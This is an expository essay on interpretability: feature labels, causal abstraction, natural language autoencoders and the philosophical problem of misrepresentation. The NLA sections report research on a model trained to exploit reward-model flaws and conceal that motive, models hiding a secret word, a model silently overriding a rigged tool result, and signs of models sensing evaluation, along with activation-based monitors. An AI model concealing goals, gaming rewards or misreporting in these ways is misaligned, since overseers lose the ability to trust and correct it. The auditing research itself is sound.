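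Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence about Mary and John going to a shop breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that parts of layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later layers use this signal to copy the other name. They found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8.

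Makelov and colleagues then used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that replacing the value along it changes the output as intended. They took the replacement values from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. They measured the percentage by which each edit reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning that no preference remains on average.

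| What they replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| the whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| one direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| that direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| one direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| that direction without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly helps the model, so it would be odd if one direction in that layer carried the order of the names. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the part of it that can't affect the output is removed. The direction in the residual stream easily passes this test.

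Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP layer's 3,072 activations feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. They think misleading directions are less common in the residual stream, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from. SAEs are also trained to reconstruct activations, not to change the model's answer, which probably makes such directions less likely among their features.

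Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They apply the test to $h_3$, which is plainly the right unit in the small network. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that replacement along that part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the right unit would fail the test.

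This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length, but the definition of replacement requires rescaling it to length one. After rescaling, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both candidates partly point along it. So the objection still applies in a different form, since the test can't distinguish the right direction from the misleading one in the example that introduced the problem.

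Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result weak because the edit changed only 4.2% of answers. An edit can remove half of a model's 0.505 to 0.495 preference for one name over another without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so three edits that each had this effect would change it.

The two sides disagree less about what the MLP layer normally does. Wu and colleagues also find that it carries hardly any information about the order of the names. A researcher who labelled the MLP direction "order of the names" because the edit worked would therefore be wrong about its role on ordinary sentences, whether or not we call the result an illusion. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*)

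### When removal changes nothing

Removing a feature can make it look unused even when the network uses it. Suppose two features carry the same signal, and the next layer takes the larger of the two. If both are at 1, removing either one leaves the result at $\max(1, 0) = 1$. Removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Sometimes the second route becomes active only after the first is removed. Makelov and colleagues (2023) cite work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components in language models, which do little on ordinary inputs but take over when another component is missing. In the Dallas example, removing the "Texas" features might leave the answer unchanged because the shortcut still leads to Austin. That would not show that the label was wrong, or even that the model normally ignores the features. Removing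 groups of features together can reveal some of these cases, but there are far too many groups to test.

### Choosing features by their effects

Researchers can't edit millions of features one by one for every task, so they usually start with those whose activations correlate with the behaviour they want to change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether scores based on these correlations predict what an edit will do, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

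The small network above shows why they may not. Because $h_2$ is always zero, changing its output weight from 2 to 0 would not change the network's output on any input. But if a researcher set $h_2$ to 1, the output would rise by 2 in the original network and stay the same in the altered one. No score based on activations and outputs from ordinary inputs could distinguish the two networks. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for edits that move activations in a direction in which the data never vary.

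A researcher with access to the network can get the missing information from its gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. If an edit adds $\Delta(H)$ to the activations $H$, its average effect on the output $F$ is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right].$$

Guo and colleagues tested this estimate on four language models and eleven tasks, including recalling capitals and doing simple arithmetic. Among removals that changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, while a linear regression on the features' activations did so in only 17–35%. The regression did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last token. It predicted no change for features active elsewhere, which counted as a wrong answer.

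One of their examples, which they picked after seeing the results, is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard importance score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

The gradient predicts the effects of an edit most accurately when the edit is small. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their maximum activation, most of the effects differed from the prediction by more than half. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment used ten times the maximum, so a gradient might have predicted its effects poorly. Even an accurate prediction of a feature's effect doesn't establish what the feature represents. Both Turkey features might represent the country, its language, or languages in general.

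### Reading a feature's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) try to infer a feature's role from the weights, without example texts. They multiply the encoder weights by the network's token embeddings to score how strongly each token should activate the feature. To find the tokens that the feature promotes, they use much the same calculation as VocabProj.

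Two further calculations concern attention, which moves information between tokens. They estimate how the feature changes what its own token attends to in the next layer and how strongly later tokens attend to that token. A feature may play an important role in attention without being clearly connected to any word, and a label drawn from typical texts will then not describe that role.

In two versions of Google's Gemma 2, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens. The exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, clear connections to input tokens were common in early layers, and clear connections to output tokens became common in late ones.

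Liu and Deng call features that pass their test "semantic", but the term is too broad for some of them. One such feature in Gemma 2 promotes words for "you" or "your" in several languages, so it seems to concern a meaning. Another promotes "Ex", "exh", "EXC" and "eks", which share only sounds or letters. The test includes a score for similar spelling, so it favours features like this.

The weights predicted real effects. Liu and Deng removed features that passed the test and compared each with a feature that failed it but was active at the same place in the text. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the feature that passed had the larger effect on its predicted token. Removing features with a predicted role in attention also changed attention far more than removing comparable features. The weight calculations cover only the direct route to the output and the next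 attention layer, so they can miss effects that build up through several layers.

### Steering with simpler directions

Simpler directions often control a model better than SAE features do. We might expect the opposite if the SAE had found the features that the model uses. CLaS-Bench (2026) tests how well different methods make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. One method takes the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of text and adds it to the activations. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this method scored 84.5 on a measure that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer, while the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. AxBench (2025), which Liu and Deng cite, also found that simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering.

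Part of the gap in CLaS-Bench may come from the choice of layer rather than from the SAEs, because the two scores come from edits at different layers (20 and 25) and the methods had different layers to choose from. Makelov and colleagues got a better result for SAEs in their 2025 paper, using the task with Mary and John. To make a direction for "Mary", they subtracted the average activations for all sentences from the average for sentences whose answer is Mary. Some newer SAEs, trained on sentences from the same task, were about as good as these directions at changing the names.

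A feature labelled "German" might reliably detect German text but have little effect on the language of the answer, so poor steering doesn't show that the label is wrong. If steering with the average difference between German and English texts works well, that doesn't show that this direction means only "German". The average includes every systematic difference between the texts, perhaps in topic and formality as well as language, and it may work because it changes all of these together. But if it steered much better than the feature in a fair comparison, that would suggest that the model uses more than a single "German" feature to write in German.

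### Matching a network to an algorithm

A label such as "Texas" usually belongs to a larger claim about the steps by which a network reaches its answer. Researchers can make such a claim precise with causal abstraction. They write down a simpler model with named variables and match each variable to some part of the network. They then check that changing the part affects the network in the way that changing the variable affects the simpler model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

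$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted change $i$ to the network $L$. Here $H$ is the simpler model, $\tau$ translates the network's values into values of $H$'s variables, and $\omega$ translates a change to the network into a change to $H$.

Their example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. In the simpler model, $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $B_2$ records whether the second does, and the model answers "yes" when $B_1 = B_2$. A small network can do the same with inputs of 0 or 1. It computes

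$$H_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad H_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

and does the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$ with $H_3$ and $H_4$. If $p = H_1 + H_2$ and $q = H_3 + H_4$, the output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}\left(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\right),$$

where zero means "yes". (The paper prints the 0.99 without its minus sign, which would give the wrong answer when neither pair matches.)

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are equal only when the first pair matches, so together they should correspond to $B_1$. We can test this with the input (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match and the answer is "yes". Replacing $H_1$ and $H_2$ with their values from an input that starts 1, 0 makes $p = 1$ and leaves $q = 0$. The output becomes 0.01, which means "no". Changing $B_1$ in the simpler model also changes its answer to "no". If the two models give the same answer after every such replacement, "the first pair matches" is a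 good label for what the two units do together.

Trained networks rarely have neurons that match variables this neatly. In earlier experiments, Geiger and others found no set of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$ in a network trained on this task, but they did find a match after rotating the activation space, which means using directions instead of neurons. If we allow rotations, we need a reason not to allow more complex transformations.

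A circuit could store whether the first pair matches as $D_1$ and compute the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four inputs, without ever storing whether the second pair matches. Because the second pair matches exactly when $D_1 = D_2$, a researcher could still translate $D_1$ and $D_2$ into $B_1$ and $B_2$ and count the circuit as an example of the simpler model. Changing $B_1$ alone would then mean also rewriting the rule that produces $D_2$.

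Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result, which Geiger and colleagues discuss. If a network solves a task, is large enough and loses almost no information between layers, then each algorithm for that task has a translation that matches it to the network, though the translation can be extremely complicated. Because each layer still contains nearly all the information in the input, the translation can compute any variable that the algorithm needs, even if the network never does. Without limits on the translation, we learn almost nothing from a successful match about which variables the network has.

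Geiger and colleagues reply that the limits should depend on the explanation's purpose. They are inclined to accept even a complicated translation if we want only to control one precisely defined behaviour. To predict what the network will do on new inputs, we need variables that fit how the network works, and they suggest linear translations as one reasonable limit. They cite experiments in which variables found this way helped predict a language model's answers when researchers changed details of a task, such as giving prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

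A linear limit could also exclude variables that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. A direction found by training on a narrow set of examples may also match the algorithm only on those examples. Suppose the second pair in the matching task always consists of faces, and some part of the network matches $B_2$ perfectly. We could label that part "same" or "same facial expression". Replacing the faces with arrows would help us choose, because only the first label implies that the match will continue.

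## Describing activations in text and rebuilding them

Every test so far starts from a label, a rule or a simpler model that somebody has proposed, but natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary English, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the information in them, though it could still be false.

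An NLA describes everything a layer holds for one token, so its description might mention the Golden Gate Bridge without indicating which direction carries that information, or whether any single direction does. NLAs therefore can't replace labels for single features, although the researchers found that the descriptions mostly agree with the SAE features active on the same token.

### From activations to text and back

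An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers run the model on a text and save its activations $h$ for one token, scaled to length one. In their main tests on Claude models, they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activations go in where the network would normally have the numbers for one of the prompt's tokens. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in all.
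3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and outputs an estimate of the original activations, $AR(z)$.

Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, for example, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

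The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2\right]},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the activations. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average had an error of 0.5 and the NLA had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached between about 0.6 and 0.8.

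Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activations. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "dog" for activations from texts about cats, and "cat" for those from texts about dogs. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the error would be just as low. The network that swapped 0 and 1 in the XOR task had the same problem, and more training on the same objective doesn't help in either case.

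Two other parts of the training push the text towards ordinary English. The first is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The researchers trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some runs ended up producing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

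The second is a penalty for drifting from that starting point. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the training objective includes the difference between the verbaliser's current probabilities for each next token and those it had after the warm start. The penalty keeps the text in the style of Claude's summaries, whether or not those summaries were right.

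Claude's summaries therefore provide the initial connection between the words in an NLA's descriptions and the activations. Claude wrote these summaries from the text alone, so they are much closer to a stereotype of what a reader would notice than to expert knowledge of the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

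### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

The verbaliser and reconstructor might have developed a private code, for example by using the order of the passages to convey something that a human reader would miss. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in what the words meant to the reconstructor and not in their exact form. (A translation would preserve a swap of "cat" and "dog", so this test can't rule one out.)

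They also ran five tests where they knew some of what the activations should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best results on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that we shouldn't rank NLAs for different models by FVE.

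One experiment tested whether a description could be used to change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results, $\Delta$. They then added it to the model's activations at the line break with strength $\alpha$:

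$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of words into a direction with roughly the expected effect. It is weaker evidence that the original activations held a plan to write "rabbit" because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise, adding a strong enough "mouse" direction might have changed the ending even without such a plan. When they replaced the activations with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding a difference, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier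 research had located the planning. The Haiku result is more convincing, and the plan in Opus may be at a different layer.

A second edit avoided the problem of promoting a word because it didn't mention any answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common than when they steered with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the edit may have worked like an extra instruction, which would show that the state affects the choice but not that it is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

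### Finding a hidden motive

The most practical test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the reward model (the system that scores a model's answers in training) and to conceal this. As a result, it had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Another language model, the auditor, had to find the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed features for particular habits, including the one for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive.

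A success rate of 12–15% is low, but it is a clear improvement on a hard task. The result depended on the layer, since descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the motive. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the reward model's flaws. It might have detected one of the habits in the activations and supplied the explanation from that knowledge. The explanation was correct, which is enough for an auditor but not for a researcher who wants to know what those activations represent.

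Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a general risk. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace a claim in its description to a particular part of the activations. A linear probe applies one set of weights to the activations, so it is much less able to add information that isn't there.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often include details that are not in the text. The description of the rabbit couplet included a quoted line about painting in a white jacket that is not in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims in descriptions from Opus 4.6, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention.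 Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

A description that makes a false claim about the text may still be accurate about the activations. For example, a passage about a dynasty might lead the model to predict a mention of one of its kings, and a description that named the king would then be right about the model even if the passage never mentioned him. This can't explain every invented quotation, but it means that checking descriptions against the text isn't quite the same as checking them against the network.

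The researchers found that removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones, but the effect was noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although we would expect it to fall if reconstruction rewarded truth.

A 2026 robustness study tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. The researchers trained two NLAs for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's usual summaries, and the other from false statements related to each text, which they asked Claude to write. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each claim in the descriptions was plausible, meaning true of the text.

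| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Training to rebuild the activations barely improved the NLA that started badly and worsened the one that started well.

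Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. In another version, the researchers ended every summary with a sentence calling for Carthage to be destroyed, and it disappeared from the descriptions within the first eighth of reinforcement learning. A sentence that is the same in every description takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement that varies with the text can help, so training is less likely to remove it.

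Much of the score may also come from a small part of the description. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. If the final token and a rough theme are enough to rebuild most of the activation, the score does little to check the rest of the description.

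These figures come from a small, fairly old model, with a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic used for it, so they probably exaggerate the problem for larger models. According to the robustness study, 64% of the claims about themes from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were plausible, compared with 28% for names and 24% for details. This NLA was more truthful than the Qwen NLAs in the table, but its FVE, which measures reconstruction, was lower than either of theirs, at 0.61.

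One response is to check claims individually. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, and compares the usual reconstructor's scores with an independent reconstructor's.

### Identifying an activation without describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld raise an objection that would apply even if every claim about the text were true. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises it by saying what it does. Their example is a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Someone could then replace the second part with a false one, perhaps that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and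 the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

A description $z$ affects the error only through $AR(z)$, so two descriptions with $AR(z_1) = AR(z_2)$ get the same score, whatever they mean in English. Šekrst and Geld compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both refer to Texas, but only the first helps to explain how a model arrives at "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

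Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, found a good example of identification. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle of describing and rebuilding works, not that the descriptions are good.

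The argument is right about the score, but the two parts of a description are not always as separate as in the "sorry" example. Activations in later layers contain information about what the model is about to write. If they contain a plan to end with "rabbit", a description that mentions the plan should help the reconstructor, and one that mentions "mouse" instead should increase the error. So the score can provide some evidence for claims about the model's next words, but much less for claims about its motives and beliefs. "The model plans to end with 'rabbit'" and "the carrot has reminded the model of rabbits" might lead to almost the same reconstruction, although only the first implies that the model will use the word.

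Šekrst and Geld accept that words about what an activation does can change the reconstruction, and they suggest using this as a test. A researcher changes only the claim about what the activation does, then rebuilds the activation from the edited text. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support that claim. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

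### Replies from independent checks

As Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest hypotheses and then check those hypotheses in other ways. They don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before any obvious clue in the question. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found data that matched.

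In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. An analysis of SAE features supported this, finding that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active before the tool replied. Because these checks could have shown the descriptions to be wrong, they provide support for the descriptions that the reconstruction score can't.

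A description is harder to check when it concerns something nobody can observe, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic reports that in a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions showed signs of this belief 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. The rate on ordinary conversations was below 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards and away from a direction associated with being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The rate rose and fell much as they had predicted.

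Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would have been the same if the activation tracked how artificial a prompt looks. In the original study, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This supports them, since the descriptions probably mentioned testing because it was the topic. But the method also rarely flagged real conversations that resembled the safety tests, such as attempts to get round the model's rules, so it isn't simply flagging prompts that look suspicious. Realistic prompts with one clear clue that they are tests, and artificial-looking requests from real users, would help to show whether the activation tracks the model's belief that it is being tested or the prompt's appearance.

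Šekrst and Geld conclude that independent checks are missing for hidden goals and deliberate deception, where people most want to use NLAs. This seems a little too strong, because researchers can measure how often the method succeeds on models whose secrets they planted. They did this for a motive in the auditing test. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did it for models trained to conceal a secret word. They used an NLA to describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. A good record on planted secrets is some reason to take a description seriously when nobody knows the answer. The strength of that reason depends on whether secrets that arise by themselves are stored in a similar way, which we can't learn from these experiments.

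### How far Anthropic trusts the descriptions

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Its researchers read the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims, and try to confirm their findings with other methods before fully trusting them. Compute also limits the method, since the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about every token it examines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

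By December 2026, tools that translate activations into text had become more central to Anthropic's safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools on models in use, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if many of the details in its descriptions are invented, because people can investigate when it raises an alarm. If a description leaves out what matters, however, there is no alarm to prompt them to investigate.

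## Telling a feature's errors from its meaning

Suppose a feature in an image model fires on horses, and a researcher finds that it also fires on a cow at night. Under the tests described so far, this would count against the label "horse", just as "coffin" counted against "coffee". But people also mistake cows for horses in the dark, and we don't conclude that their concept of a horse includes cows. The feature may mean "horse" and have misfired, or it may mean "horse or cow at night", in which case it was right to fire.

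*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* uses this example to explain what philosophers call the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "horse or cow at night". Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984. Anyone who thinks features represent things has to deal with it, because if we can always add a supposed mistake to a feature's meaning, no feature is ever wrong.

### Why correlation can't decide

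Say the feature fires on all 980 horses and all 20 night cows in a test set, and on nothing else. The label "horse" then has a precision of 0.98, and "horse or cow at night" has a precision of 1. Both have perfect recall. Any score based on how well a label predicts activations will be higher for the longer label, even if the 20 firings on cows were mistakes. So a feature with a single meaning can look polysemantic just because it sometimes misfires.

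Fred Dretske's 1981 theory of information leads to the same conclusion. On that theory, a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ only if, given suitable background conditions, $P(C \mid R) = 1$. Here the probability that a horse is present when the feature fires is 0.98, so the feature doesn't indicate horses, though it does indicate "horse or cow at night". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something required carrying information in this strict sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

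Looser measures of information don't help distinguish a feature's errors from its meaning. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image. At first they reach left for an object on the right, even though their visual system carries as much information about location as anyone else's. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the claim that large models converge on one representation of reality. They argue that similar patterns of activation in two models don't show what either model represents, because both might make the same mistake, such as confusing cows with horses at night.

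The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out Fodor's objections to separating errors from meaning by counting only responses in good light. Under this rule, a feature might mean "horse in good light" rather than "horse". Even if it means "horse" by day, the rule doesn't prevent it from meaning "horse or cow" by night.

Dretske proposed a learning period instead. A teacher trains the learner on clear cases until some internal state has the function of responding to horses, and any later response to a cow is an error. Fodor replied that a cow seen at night would also have triggered the state just before training ended, so the learner may equally have learned "horse or cow". Appealing to what the teacher intended would be circular, because the theory is supposed to explain how thoughts, including the teacher's, get their meaning. Fodor's reply is a little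 less convincing for neural networks. If the training data had included a picture of a cow at night labelled "cow", the loss would have risen and training would have adjusted the weights, though this adjustment counts as a correction only because somebody labelled the picture.

Fodor's own solution is that the feature means "horse" if it fires on cows only because it fires on horses, and not the other way round. We could test this by retraining a network to stop the feature firing on horses and checking whether it still fires on cows at night, then doing the reverse. However, both responses may depend on a horse-like outline, in which case the theory implies that the feature means the outline. A researcher can also switch the feature on directly, and that activation doesn't depend on horses at all.

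### Meaning from function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist because pumping helped earlier animals survive, while the noise was a by-product. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that has stopped still has that function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantics applies this idea to meaning. On this view, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction.

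The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes several versions, including Ruth Millikan's, in which the content of a state depends on the "consumers" that use it and on the match between state and world that has helped them do their job in the past. In a network, the consumers are the later layers. If they used the feature to output "horse", and this worked because the pictures contained horses, the feature means "horse" and is in error when it fires on cows.

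Networks don't evolve by natural selection, but Nicholas Shea's theory of representation also allows functions that come from learning. He defines a task function as something a system does robustly because selection or learning has stabilised it. In his theory, a component represents a property if its correlation with that property helps to explain how the system performs its task function.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, makes this fairly concrete. Let $w$ be the weights that feed into a neuron, $a_i$ the neuron's activation on training example $i$, and $\ell_i$ the loss on that example. One training step on $N$ examples, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights by

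$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial a_i}\, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial w}.$$

If $\partial \ell_i / \partial a_i$ is negative, stronger firing would reduce the loss on that example, so training on it adjusts the weights to make the neuron fire more. A positive derivative has the opposite effect. The function theory's implications for the horse feature therefore depend on the night cows in the training data.

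| Night cows in the training data | Effect of training | What the feature means |
|---|---|---|
| many, marked "cow" | discouraged firing on them | "horse", so firing on a night cow is an error |
| many, wrongly marked "horse" | encouraged firing on them | "horse or cow at night", or perhaps "what annotators call a horse" |
| many, in a task where horses and cows need the same answer | encouraged firing on both | something broader, such as "large farm animal" |
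| none | neither | not settled by the cows |

To apply the theory, a researcher would need to know which training examples activated the feature, the correct answer for each, and whether the feature's firing raised or lowered the loss during training. They would also need to know how later layers used the feature. Without that, they could mistake a by-product, like the heart's thump, for the function. For example, a feature may fire on hay only because hay often appears in pictures of horses. Outside researchers usually don't have a commercial model's training data or earlier weights.

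Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are even harder to assign a function to, because the SAE was trained to reconstruct the network's activations, not to perform the network's task. If such a feature had the function of tracking horses, that function would have to come from the training of the original network, which shaped the weights that write to and read from the feature's direction.

The theory does explain one earlier result well. Heap and colleagues found features in networks with random weights that each fired reliably on a single word. No process had selected those features for a function, so on this view they carry information about the words without representing them.

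### Three objections to functions

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. This Swampman would behave like the original but would have no history of selection or learning, so its states would have no functions or content. Cappelen and Dever say this is arguably a bad result. The AI equivalent would be a random number generator that happened to produce the exact weights of a trained image model. The copy's "horse" feature would fire on the same pictures and have the same effects as the original's, but it would have no meaning.

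Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback. The states of a network with frozen weights might never acquire it. This matters little in practice, since the networks people study have all had some training. But if the theory is right, the weights alone can't determine what a feature means, as with Twin Earth.

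Functions can also be indeterminate. Dretske's example is an ocean bacterium that dies in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which leads it down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead it up into water that kills it. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Selection favoured indicating both, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the magnetic field.

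A feature that detects horses by their outline raises the same difficulty. Millikan and Karen Neander reply to a similar case, in which rabbits have neurons that fire on dogs and on anything that looks like a dog. Dogs explain why the neurons spread through the rabbit population, because only the dogs, and not the lookalikes, eat rabbits. The reply works less well for an image classifier, because the loss depends on the image's label, whether or not a real horse was photographed.

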